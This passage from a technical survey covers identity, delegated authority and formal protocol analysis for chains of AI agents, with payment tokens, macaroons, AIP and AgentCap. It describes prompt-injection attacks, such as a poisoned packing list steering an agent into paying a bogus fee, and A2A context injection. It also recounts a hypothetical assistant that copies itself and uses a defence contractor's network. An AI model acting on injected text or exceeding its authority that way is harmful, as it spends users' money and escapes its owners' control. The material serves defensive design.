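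These anchors also identify only the next agent in the chain, because A2A authenticates each hop separately, as Lotfi and colleagues point out. C can establish that B is calling, but not that the request began with the firm.

### What the identity is an identity of

Once A has verified B's key, it still has to know what the key identifies, which could be the company that runs B, the software, the model, or the particular copy that is answering. Otsuka and colleagues separate the trained model from the configured agent (its instructions, tools and credentials) and from the running process. They treat permission from a person or company as another kind of identity, which any of these can carry. Zou and colleagues would bind the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment into one credential, with a separately verifiable signature for each. Someone who took over the operator's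 servers could then not pass off different code as the developer's. Their proposal, InterSAGE, is still a design, and its proofs and performance tests are yet to come.

These distinctions matter when the usual ways of identifying an agent give different answers. Suppose B's provider replaces its model with a cheaper one. The company, the key and the card are unchanged, so every signature still verifies. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent as its identity, memory and executable body, with the model as a replaceable part, so by that definition B may well be the same agent. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived agent identities, can record that events before and after a change belong to one identity, but it does not determine whether the agent still has "the same mind".

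*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) makes this measurable by replacing the model, keeping the rest of the agent fixed and comparing behaviour before and after. The comparison uses the agent's own assessment, an independent model's judgement, and a program that checks decisions against known correct answers. This seems the most useful approach for A, whose difficulty is practical. If the old B classified 200 shipments correctly, those results are only weak evidence that the new B is competent, even though the key shows that the same provider is responsible for both. A also can't rely on being told about the change. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, give no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. Proving which model ran requires other methods, such as hardware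 attestation.

Suppose forty copies of B share one key and a poisoned packing list hijacks one of them. A can prove that B's provider signed the bad payment order, which may be enough for a refund. But the signature doesn't show the provider which copy to shut down, and revoking the key stops all forty. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would avoid this by giving every running instance its own identity. Current practice is far from this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities.

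Separate keys don't fully solve the problem either, because someone who copies a running agent can copy its key too. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* distinguishes migration, in which an agent moves to another machine, from replication, which leaves two copies running. A may be unable to tell which has happened. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing the uniqueness of an instance requires binding that instance to hardware.

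The third case is the reverse, with one operator behind a thousand agents. The operator creates a key and registers a domain for each agent, and all the signatures verify. A signature can show that two messages came from the same key, but different keys are no evidence of different owners. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues call a malicious provider with a new domain a low-barrier threat, since domains are cheap and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. If the firm blocks one of the agents, it can hire another the next day without knowing that the same operator runs both. The operator can also use such agents as fake reviewers in reputation systems. More cryptography at the level of keys won't solve this. Someone has to connect keys to legal entities, for example by checking company registrations, which is slow, costs money and excludes some honest newcomers.

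### Identity, conduct and accountability

A verified identity alone is no reason to expect good behaviour, because agent B could hold a licensed broker's key and still sell the firm's customer list. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can respond differently to identical inputs, so even a credential that identified its exact weights could not guarantee what the agent will do next. Sharif's framework likewise treats trust as a policy decision that draws on identity but is distinct from it.

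Identity matters because it changes what happens after an agent acts, and agents' owners know this in advance. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), illustrates what goes wrong without it. A user approves an assistant's offer to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. One agent in the chain authorised the routing, but no company admits to running it, and other agents that might have explained what happened no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers.

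With such a link, the firm can demand its money back from B's provider, sue it or stop hiring it. A provider that expects this has a reason to make its agent behave well. Identity therefore supports an inference about conduct, but only if the firm notices misconduct and connects it to the key, and the owner has something to lose and cannot easily return under another name.

In the shipment, these premises hold fairly well for payments, because the bank statement shows whether C took too much. They hold badly for the customer list, because the firm may never discover a leak. Even if it does, B's signature on the customs declaration is no evidence that B was responsible, since the firm's own systems also held the list. A provider can also dispute what its signature means. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for agents, notes that a valid signature proves only that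 someone used the key, not that its owner approved the action. Contracts can assign that risk to the owner, as they often do between companies, but Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has set up a liability framework specifically for autonomous agents.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding people accountable will not be enough, because owners can't fully control what capable agents do. They want the law to be able to penalise agents directly. For a penalty to reach whatever caused the harm, agents need "thick" identity, meaning stable units with coherent goals. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, and that acts only through a unique digital certificate. AI systems in charge of an A-corp's money and computing power would have reason to share control only with systems whose goals match theirs, and badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt.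 This argument is about the long run, and a badly organised A-corp could do considerable harm before its money ran out. The more modest part of the proposal, an identifiable human owner behind every certificate, would already help with the thousand agents, provided someone checks the owners.

### Standards work at the IETF and NIST

The IETF's work on agent identity is mostly at the draft stage. Anyone can submit a draft, so one on the IETF's site may have no support beyond its author. Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. One such draft, by Sharif and dated August 2026, sorts the problem into identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust, but defines no protocol. It also reports Sharif's own survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4% of which had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages.

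Trujillo (2026), another August draft, bases an agent's identity on its software. A certificate authority would sign the template from which a provider creates its agents, and each new agent would carry a verifiable record linking it to that template. This would help A tell B's approved software from a modified version, although two genuine copies could still behave differently.

AIMS, a draft submitted to the IETF's working group on workload identity, is broader. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as a combination of existing standards that covers an agent's credentials from creation to retirement. Its security sections were still unfinished in April 2026.

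Narrower specifications are closer to use. AGNTCY reports that the IETF is standardising, as Client ID Metadata Documents, the web-address identification that MCP recommends. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a working-group draft from March, would replace the IETF's existing advice on tokens.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues report that by April 2026 its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper naming five areas to work on, and that its AI centre, CAISI, had launched an initiative on agent standards in February. The concept paper contains no implementation guidance, so developers can't yet derive concrete controls from it.

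## Authority: proving what a sub-agent is permitted to do

When C asks the firm's bank to pay the customs duty, C's key shows the bank who is asking. The bank also has to decide whether C may spend the firm's money, although the firm has never heard of C. Any permission C has must have come from the firm through A and B, so the bank needs a way to check whether C's request follows from the firm's original instruction.

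### Speaking for someone else

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, supply a logic for this, with two main kinds of statement. "$A$ says $s$" means that one may proceed as though $A$ had made the statement $s$, which can also be a request. "$A$ speaks for $B$", written $A \Rightarrow B$, means that $B$ counts as saying whatever $A$ says:

$$(A \Rightarrow B) \supset \big((A \text{ says } s) \supset (B \text{ says } s)\big)$$

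The symbol $\supset$ means "implies". $A$ and $B$ can be people, companies, programs or keys. A computer receives statements directly only from keys and other channels, so the bank starts with "C's key says $s$" and uses C's certificate to attribute $s$ to C.

The logic also has a handoff axiom, which lets $A$ appoint anyone to speak for $A$:

$$\big(A \text{ says } (B \Rightarrow A)\big) \supset (B \Rightarrow A)$$

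Lampson and colleagues justify it by pointing out that $B$ could otherwise have asked $A$ to make each statement itself, with the same effect.

In this form the relation is too strong for the shipment, because a C that spoke for the firm could also empty its account. But Lampson and colleagues allow a qualified version that covers only certain statements. Let $\Rightarrow_n$ mean "speaks for, on single payments of up to $n$ euros for this shipment". Suppose the duty is 140 euros and the parties have signed four statements:

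1. Firm says ($A \Rightarrow_{2000}$ Firm)
2. $A$ says ($B \Rightarrow_{600} A$)
3. $B$ says ($C \Rightarrow_{150} B$)
4. $C$ says "pay the customs office 140 euros"

Under the handoff axiom, the three appointments count as true. C's request is under 150 euros, so B says it too. It is also under 600, so A says it, and under 2,000, so the firm says it. The bank's rule is to pay when the firm says so, so it pays.

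If C asks for 900 euros, the derivation fails because C speaks for B only up to 150. If B had appointed C for payments of up to 5,000 euros, C's request would count as B's, but it would still not count as the firm's, because B speaks for A only up to 600. In this logic, B can sign a grant that exceeds its own authority, but the excess has no effect.

B might instead tell the bank that the firm has approved 900 euros. In the logic this is "B says (Firm says $s$)", which does not imply "Firm says $s$". Lampson and colleagues call this quoting and warn that whoever quotes may be mistaken or lying. An approval that reaches C as ordinary text through A and B is also a quotation.

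### Permissions attached to keys, and proofs that travel with requests

With ordinary certificates, the bank would get C's name from C's certificate and look it up in a database of companies' permissions. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) criticizes this approach as indirect. The certificate identifies the key's holder, but the bank wants to know whether it can trust the key for this purpose. A mistake in the database can also do as much damage as a mistake in the certificate.

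PolicyMaker, a system by Blaze and colleagues, attaches permitted actions directly to cryptographic keys. One key might sign purchase orders of up to \$500 alone, and of up to \$5,000 if a second authorised key countersigns. Blaze and colleagues used the term "trust management" for the general problem of stating policies and credentials, deciding whether the credentials satisfy the policy, and relying on trusted third parties.

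This suits delegation between strangers, because the bank can accept C's key without knowing C's name. The firm will still want a name if the money goes missing. PolicyMaker also doesn't interpret the requests it approves, so the bank's own software has to decide what counts as a customs charge.

Someone still has to find the path from the bank's policy to C's request. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) gives this work to the requester. Its logic is so expressive that no algorithm can find a proof for every true statement, but checking a finished proof is simple. C would therefore send the bank its request, the signed delegations and a proof that together they justify the payment. This approach is now usually called proof-carrying authorisation. One attraction for agents is that the bank does not have to trust C's language model to build the proof correctly. If a poisoned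 document leads C to submit an invalid proof, the bank's checker rejects it.

Appel and Felten also define an operator that fits limited authority well:

$$A \text{ controls } s \;\equiv\; \big((A \text{ says } s) \supset s\big)$$

If the firm controls "pay 140 euros", and the firm says that C controls it, then C controls it. "Controls" covers one statement at a time, whereas this version of "speaks for" passes on all of a party's rights.

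To build a proof, C needs to know the relevant part of the bank's policy, which the bank may not want to publish. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built a version that can assemble a policy from pieces on different hosts and hide some of those pieces from unauthorised clients (*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*).

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority it really has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it write the debugging output over the billing records.

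The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare but no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file, so Hardy calls it a confused deputy. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and Tymshare could add more.

A payment agent with many customers is in the same position. Suppose C has standing access to a hundred companies' accounts, and B sends it an account number that belongs to somebody else. C has the authority to pay from that account, so the bank would see nothing wrong with the payment.

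Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. Its cryptographic form is a capability token. If C pays only with tokens that its customers supply, B can't make C spend another company's money, because B has no token for that company's account.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted text leads an agent to misuse the user's authority. Capabilities limit the loss here but don't prevent it, because B would use a token it rightly holds to pay the "port release fee" in the packing list.

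### Four ways to pass authority on

In OAuth, the usual method is token exchange. B sends the bank's authorisation server the token it received and asks for a narrower one for C. The server applies its policy and issues a new token. Under the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, the new token can include a record of actors:

```json
{ "sub": "small-firm",
  "scope": "pay-customs",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-c",
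    "act": { "sub": "agent-b",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" } } } }
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and the inner ones identify earlier agents. The token exchange standard provides a field for recording the original chain, but the field is optional. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for agent credentials, therefore goes too far in objecting that token exchange leaves no record of that chain. The server writes the record by itself, so it contains no signature from A or B.

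Prakash's other objections seem right. Only the bank's server can narrow a token, so B has to contact it at every handover, and the server won't recognise B unless the companies have connected their login systems in advance. In return, the bank can see each handover and refuse it.

Macaroons let the holder do the narrowing. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them as a more flexible alternative to web cookies. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a short code that serves as its signature. The bank computes the first code from a root secret $K$, and whoever adds a caveat computes the next code from the current one:

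$$\mathrm{sig}_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad \mathrm{sig}_{i+1} = \mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{sig}_i, \mathrm{caveat}_{i+1})$$

HMAC combines a secret key with a message to produce a code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. Suppose A holds a macaroon with the caveat "amount at most 2,000" and the code $\mathrm{sig}_1$. To give B less authority, A adds "amount at most 600", computes $\mathrm{sig}_2$ with $\mathrm{sig}_1$ as the key, and passes B everything except $\mathrm{sig}_1$. B can add caveats in the same way, without contacting the bank. B can't remove A's caveat, because that would require $\mathrm{sig}_1$, which B can't recover from $\mathrm{sig}_2$.

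The bank checks a macaroon by starting from the root secret $K$ and recomputing every code in turn. Without $K$, C can't compute even the first code, so it can't tell whether B's macaroon is genuine until the bank accepts or refuses it. If the bank gave C the secret, C could make macaroons for any amount. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older systems based on authorisation logic are efficiency and ease of adoption.

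Their main innovation is the third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. The firm could add a caveat requiring approval from its accounts department, and the bank would then refuse to pay until C had obtained that approval.

Biscuit tokens replace the root secret with public keys. Each holder appends a signed block of restrictions, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain, so C can examine B's token before starting work. Holders write the restrictions in Datalog, a small logic language. A limit of 150 euros might read `check if amount($a), $a <= 150`.

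The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, covers only purchases. In its original version, a user signs either a cart mandate, which approves particular goods at an exact price, or an intent mandate, which sets conditions under which an agent may buy while the user is away. A signed cart mandate is better evidence of what the firm wanted, but someone has to be there to sign it, and the firm hired A so that nobody would have to approve each step. An intent mandate avoids those approvals but leaves A to interpret the conditions.

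### The Agent Identity Protocol and AgentCap

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit by adding identities for agents and rules for carrying tokens over A2A, MCP and ordinary web requests. Whoever starts the task signs a block that sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers. An agent that delegates appends a block, signed with its own key, that names the recipient and states a purpose. This block may only narrow the limits. When the work is done, the last agent can append the cost and a fingerprint of the result, but by default these are its own unchecked claims.

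The checks take very little time. Verifying a single-hop token took 0.049 milliseconds in the Rust version and 0.189 in the Python version, and verifying a chain of five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds in both. Each hop adds 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of an average 2.75 seconds, and the models took almost all the rest. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so the figures don't include network delays between companies.

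AIP also rejected all six attacks in Prakash's security test. Each was repeated 100 times, but the checks are deterministic, so the repetitions add little. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. They missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without a stated purpose, because they have no rule against either. AIP requires a stated purpose but accepts any text that isn't empty. The test left out harder cases that Prakash lists as unsolved, including replay of a token before it expires, misuse within the granted scope, and collusion between agents.

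The signatures reveal any change to a limit, and the verifier's software compares the limits to check that none has been widened. Prakash describes the ban on widening as a cryptographic guarantee, but it also depends on this software, which AIP assumes is correct and run by an honest operator. Zou and colleagues would start the chain earlier, with limits that the agent's developer signs, so that a mistake in the operator's policy could not give the agent authority that the developer had excluded.

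Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place the check in front of every tool call. Their system, AgentCap, issues a short-lived token for one action on one resource. If an agent delegates the token, the new token (marked with a prime) must satisfy

$$a' = a,\quad r' = r,\quad b' \le b,\quad e' \le e,\quad d' < d$$

where $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the budget, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of further handovers allowed. The budget is a number of calls rather than a sum of money.

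A gateway checks the chain from the last agent back to the root. At each hop it verifies the signature, compares the limits with a saved copy of the parent's, and looks for a revocation. It then verifies the root token with the policy engine's key. The gateway never relies on an earlier result. The full check takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels.

AgentCap also partly protects against the "port release fee" attack. It records where the arguments of a call came from, and can refuse a payee whose name appears only in untrusted text such as the packing list. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with injected instructions. Attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 45.6% of the time without AgentCap and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used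 arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to mark. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They leave that to future work, along with delegation between independently run agents, so AgentCap does not yet cover a chain like the one from A to C.

### From 2,000 euros to 150

The shipment needs features from several of these designs. Suppose the firm and the agents sign the following links, each of which names the recipient's public key:

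| Signed by | Given to | Limit per payment | Permitted payees | Expires | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | A | €2,000 | Carriers, customs office | Friday | 2 |
| A | B | €600 | Customs office | Thursday | 1 |
| B | C | €150 | Customs office | Wednesday | 0 |

On Tuesday, C sends the bank all three links and a signed request to pay the customs office 140 euros. The bank is the enforcement point, the component that sees the request and can refuse it. It goes through six steps:

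1. Verify the firm's signature with the key it has on file for the firm.
2. Verify A's signature with the key that the firm's link names, and B's with the key that A's link names.
3. Confirm that no link is wider than the one before it in amount, payees, expiry or handovers.
4. Confirm that no link has expired and nobody has revoked one.
5. Verify C's signature on the request, and confirm that the request is new.
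6. Compare the request with the last link.

Every check succeeds and the bank pays. If C asks for 900 euros instead, the first five steps still succeed, but the bank refuses because 900 is more than 150.

C can't change the limit from 150 to 900 euros without invalidating B's signature. B could sign a new link for 900 euros, but the bank would reject it because it exceeds B's own limit of 600. But if A signed B a new link for 1,000 euros, B could give C 900 and the bank would pay. The lower limits protect the firm only as long as the agents that set them are honest. If all three agents are dishonest, the firm can count only on its own limit of 2,000 euros per payment.

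A short induction shows that no hop can widen authority. If $G_i$ is the set of requests that link $i$ permits, then $G_n \subseteq G_1$ for a chain of any length $n$ that the bank accepts.

- For a chain of one link, $G_1 \subseteq G_1$.
- Suppose the claim holds for $k$ links, so $G_k \subseteq G_1$. The bank accepts another link only if $G_{k+1} \subseteq G_k$. Therefore $G_{k+1} \subseteq G_1$.

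For macaroons, the bank doesn't need to compare the links. A new caveat permitting the set $S$ gives $G_{k+1} = G_k \cap S$, which can't be larger than $G_k$. A holder who adds "amount at most 5,000" doesn't change what the macaroon permits.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or steal a key, that the firm's key really belongs to the firm, and that the bank compares every field correctly. Numbers and dates are easy to compare, but categories are harder because the bank and the agents may disagree about whether a port fee is a customs charge. The proof also covers only authority that comes from this chain. C may hold tokens from other customers, so the confused deputy problem can arise again.

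### Two budgets of 1,500 euros

The induction considers one request at a time, so it proves that each payment stays within the firm's limit but not that the total does.

Suppose A gives B a token for 1,500 euros and gives D, a carrier's agent, another for 1,500. Each token is within A's limit. B spends 1,300 euros and D spends 1,400, so the firm pays 2,700 euros, although both chains are valid and neither agent has exceeded its limit. The same can happen in a single chain, because C can make many payments of 140 euros with a token that allows 150 per payment.

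By design, AIP does not limit the total budget across tokens. Prakash describes its budgets as ceilings for each token rather than running balances, and leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. AgentCap's rule $b' \le b$ likewise compares one child's budget with its parent's. On its own, the rule would let an agent with five calls left delegate five calls to each of two others.

A could avoid the problem by dividing its budget, say 1,200 euros for D and 800 for B, and making each figure a total rather than a limit per payment. But if B's costs come to 850 euros, the job stalls even if D has money to spare. The firm would also have to rely on A to divide the budget correctly, since a verifier that receives only B's chain can't check what A gave D.

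The better solution is for the bank to keep a running total for the firm's original token. Every derived link leads back to that token, so the bank can add up the payments from all branches of the delegation. The bank has to check and update the total in one operation, or two requests that arrive together could both pass. This works because the money comes from one account. If B and D bill the firm separately through different banks, neither bank sees the total, so it has to be kept in a shared record instead.

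### Copied and cancelled tokens

In the example, the last link names C's key, so a thief who copies the links can't use them without that key. A bearer token works for anyone who has it. Macaroons are bearer tokens, but a caveat can tie them to a network address or, as Birgisson and colleagues prefer, to the cryptographic identity of a connection.

Binding a token to a key requires B to know C's key before it can delegate, which makes it harder to use a new agent at short notice. A thief who captures a complete signed request can still send it again, so the bank has to record recent requests or require a fresh random number in each one. Binding also doesn't protect against injected instructions, because C signs the resulting request itself.

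Cancelling authority is slower than granting it. If the firm cancels the job at 10:05 and C's token runs until 11:00, a bank that checks only the expiry time will accept payments for another 55 minutes. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour and leaves proper revocation to a later version. The protocol lets an identity document name a revocation list, but no reference implementation checks it. Short lifetimes are awkward for slow work. If customs holds the goods for three days, B has to keep requesting new tokens, and both A and the firm's system must be available to issue them.

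The bank could consult a revocation list before each payment, but the list would have to be both secure and always available, which Lampson and colleagues consider very hard to achieve. They suggest requiring two sources to agree that a permission is valid. The firm could keep its main key offline and use it to sign a permission that lasts a week, while a small online service confirms every ten minutes that the permission still holds. If an attacker takes over the online service, the worst result is a delay in revocation.

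Revocation also has to reach agents further down the chain, so when the firm cancels B's authority, C's should end too. The bank can enforce this if it receives the whole chain and checks every link, as AgentCap's gateway does. With token exchange, C holds a separate token, so the server has to record which token C's came from. None of these methods recovers money that C has already paid.

### Choosing a reasonable carrier

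Suppose the firm tells A to choose a reasonable carrier. One carrier charges 600 euros and another 1,450 for the same service. A's token permits both payments, and no field in it could express "reasonable". If $I$ is the set of actions the firm would approve of and $G$ is the set the token permits, attenuation keeps every agent's actions inside $G$, but $G$ is usually much larger than $I$.

The firm can replace the word with a rule that a program can check: the carrier must be on an approved list, and its price must be within 10% of the lowest of three quotes. This would rule out the carrier at 1,450 euros if A had obtained the cheaper quote. However, A could collect three inflated quotes, and the rule might exclude a more expensive carrier that the firm would have preferred because it handles lithium batteries well. Narrower rules bring $G$ closer to $I$, but they also leave less room for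 the judgement the firm wanted from an agent.

AgentCap requires every request to state an intent from an approved list, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that the model supplies this statement and that it is not evidence of good intentions. The requirement only stops an agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose while declaring another.

The customer list is a harder case, because a token that lets B read it doesn't limit what B does with the contents. Lampson and colleagues explicitly exclude policies that keep secrets from spreading, because their logic covers who may make a request, not where information goes afterwards. Prakash similarly treats malicious behaviour within the granted scope as something a token cannot prevent.

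### Predicting where a right can end up

A bank checks a chain to decide whether to allow one request. The firm may also want to know whether C could ever gain access to its reserve account, given all the ways agents can change each other's permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

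Their model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. Anyone checking for safety first removes the trusted parties from the table, because they could grant the right but won't.

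The proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into such a system. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a row, each symbol and each internal state becomes a right, and each step of the machine becomes a command. The right that represents the final state appears exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues also show that there is a fixed system for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table.

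The theorem does not rule out proofs for particular systems, as they take care to point out, and several restrictions make the problem solvable:

- If each command performs only one operation, safety is decidable. The restriction is severe, because such a system can't create a file and record its owner in the same command. The general problem for this class is NP-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in part of the 1976 proof and corrected it.
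- If no command can create anything, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it impractical for large systems.
- In a more specialised system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

A ban on creation would work badly for agents, which routinely start new sub-agents. Chains that can only narrow authority avoid the difficulty without such a ban. By the induction above, if the firm's first link excludes the reserve account, no later link in the chain can include it, however many agents join, so the firm only has to read its own link.

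The general problem returns when agents can also obtain authority from other sources or combine what they hold. A company with a fixed list of permissions can still analyse them in advance. AgentCap's analyser checked all 28 pairs of eight permissions in a customer-service policy and found that no agent could combine access to sensitive data with a channel to the outside. It also found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao could run this analysis because they had the complete policy. The firm has no such list for A, B and C, since A2A has no delegation rule and each provider writes its own rules.

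## Formal analysis of the protocols: what has been proved and refuted

The firm can rely on its first link only because the bank refuses any chain that widens it. A2A has no such rule, so the firm also needs to know what a dishonest agent could do while following A2A exactly. Researchers have used formal verification to find out.

### Proofs about messages and searches through states

Symbolic provers such as Tamarin and ProVerif suit questions about messages. They usually assume the attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983, who controls the network. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) says this attacker can intercept, replay, drop and compose messages. The model assumes perfect encryption, so the attacker can't guess secrets and can read an encrypted message only with the right key.

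In Tamarin, an analyst writes each step of the protocol as a rule that uses up some facts and produces others. One rule might say that if B holds its signing key and has decided on a payment order, the signed order appears on the network, where the attacker can pick it up. The analyst then writes down the property to prove. For payment orders it could be

$$\forall m, i:\ \mathrm{Accept}_C(B, m)@i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\ \mathrm{Send}_B(m)@j$$

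This means that whenever C accepts an order $m$ as B's at step $i$, B sent $m$ at some earlier step $j$. The formula rules out forgery but not replay, because one order from B could justify two payments by C. A stronger version, which cryptographers call injective, requires B to have sent $m$ separately for each time C accepts it.

Tamarin sets no limit on the number of agents, messages or protocol runs, as *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains. A property it proves therefore holds however many customers B and C have. However, its search may never finish, leaving the analyst with neither a proof nor an attack. ProVerif uses a similar attacker model and also handles unlimited runs, but its simplifications sometimes make it report attacks that aren't possible in the protocol.

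Model checkers suit questions about what each party has stored and in what order things happen. In TLA+, a language by Leslie Lamport, an analyst describes the possible starting states, the steps that can change them, and an invariant, a condition that every reachable state must satisfy. The TLC model checker then tries every sequence of steps in a small version of the system, such as one with three agents. If it reaches a state that breaks the invariant, it prints the steps that led there. Zheng and Zhang (2026) chose TLC for agent protocols in *AgentRFC* partly because they could turn these lists of steps into tests of real software.

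In Alloy, the analyst describes objects and the relations between them, such as which client owns which conversation. Alloy then searches possible arrangements up to a chosen size for one that breaks a rule.

Some projects need both kinds of tool. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a design in which an AI agent inside protected hardware audits private data. The paper used TLC to check that the three parties' records stay consistent, and Tamarin to prove that the private data never leaks to a network attacker and that an accepted verdict came from a genuine auditing session.

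### Needham-Schroeder and the dishonest insider

The most famous example of a proof that depended on its choice of adversary concerns a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Two parties use it to confirm each other's identity. If each already has the other's public key, the protocol takes three messages:

1. $A \to B: \{N_A, A\}_B$
2. $B \to A: \{N_A, N_B\}_A$
3. $A \to B: \{N_B\}_B$

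$N_A$ and $N_B$ are fresh random numbers, and $\{\dots\}_B$ means that only B can decrypt the contents. When A gets $N_A$ back, it knows that B read the first message. When B gets $N_B$ back, it concludes that A is on the other end.

In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham derived the intended guarantees of the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol in a logic that assumed the participants were honest. Gavin Lowe dropped this assumption in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) and used a model checker to find an attack by a participant with a valid key.

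Suppose D, the carrier's agent, is dishonest, and A contacts D for an ordinary reason:

1. A sends D the message $\{N_A, A\}_D$. D decrypts it, encrypts the contents for B and sends them on, posing as A.
2. B replies with $\{N_A, N_B\}_A$. D can't read this but passes it to A, who takes it for D's own reply.
3. A returns $\{N_B\}_D$. D now knows $N_B$ and sends $\{N_B\}_B$ to B.

B has received the right number and concludes that it is talking to A. A decrypted the message D needed, so D did not have to break any encryption. Lowe's repair adds B's name to the second message, making it $\{N_A, N_B, B\}_A$. A expects D's name there, so it stops when it sees B's.

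The 1989 derivation and the 1996 attack are consistent because the theorem did not cover adversaries like D. In the notation used earlier for formal proofs, D was not in the adversary class $\mathcal{E}$. Modern symbolic analyses normally include insiders by giving the attacker some participants' keys. Including insiders matters a great deal for agent protocols, because A2A exists to connect companies that don't know each other, and any of them may be D.

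### Eleven flaws for a compliant adversary

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues analysed version 1.0 of A2A against an adversary even more restricted than D. This compliant adversary logs in under its own identity and obeys every MUST and SHOULD in the specification. All parties also turn on the optional safeguards, such as signed Agent Cards. Any attack that still works must therefore be possible because A2A lacks a rule to prevent it.

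A2ABreak uses language models to build a formal model from the specification's text. It extracted 929 separate statements, of which 283 describe a state or a change of state. It built a first model from these with 38 states and 245 transitions, then merged duplicates, which left 37 states and 76 transitions. The system then searched the model for sequences of steps that violate a security goal. People checked the results between stages. One complete run cost \$40.97 in language-model fees.

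Five searches produced 17 candidate flaws. The automated check rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, removed a duplicate and four false alarms, and confirmed 11. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it to find attacks. All nine attacks it proposed failed, mostly because some rule already prohibited them.

It is hard to say how many flaws A2ABreak missed. On 14 older protocols with known models, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so its model of A2A may also lack some transitions. Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws found. The two figures are consistent only if recall is 100%, so they must have calculated F1 as if the 11 confirmed flaws were the only ones.

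Several of the 11 flaws involve availability. An agent can leave a task paused for authorisation indefinitely, because A2A sets no time limit, and agents that delegate in a circle can end up waiting for each other. Others involve live updates that continue after a client has lost access, or notification addresses that nobody verifies. Lotfi and colleagues describe three of the flaws in detail.

**Context injection.** B may keep a history for each context ID, the label that groups related messages. A2A ties a task to the client that created it but has no rule about who owns a context. Suppose another customer of B's learns the ID of the context in which B has discussed the firm's shipments. The customer logs in normally and sends a new message with that ID. B opens a task for the customer, reads the history as background and may reveal the firm's prices or earlier approvals in its answer.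 The customer's message also stays in the history, where it can distort B's later work for the firm.

The proposed repair is for B's server to record who created each context and reject everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it. If $\mathrm{ctx}(t)$ is the context of task $t$, the new invariant is roughly

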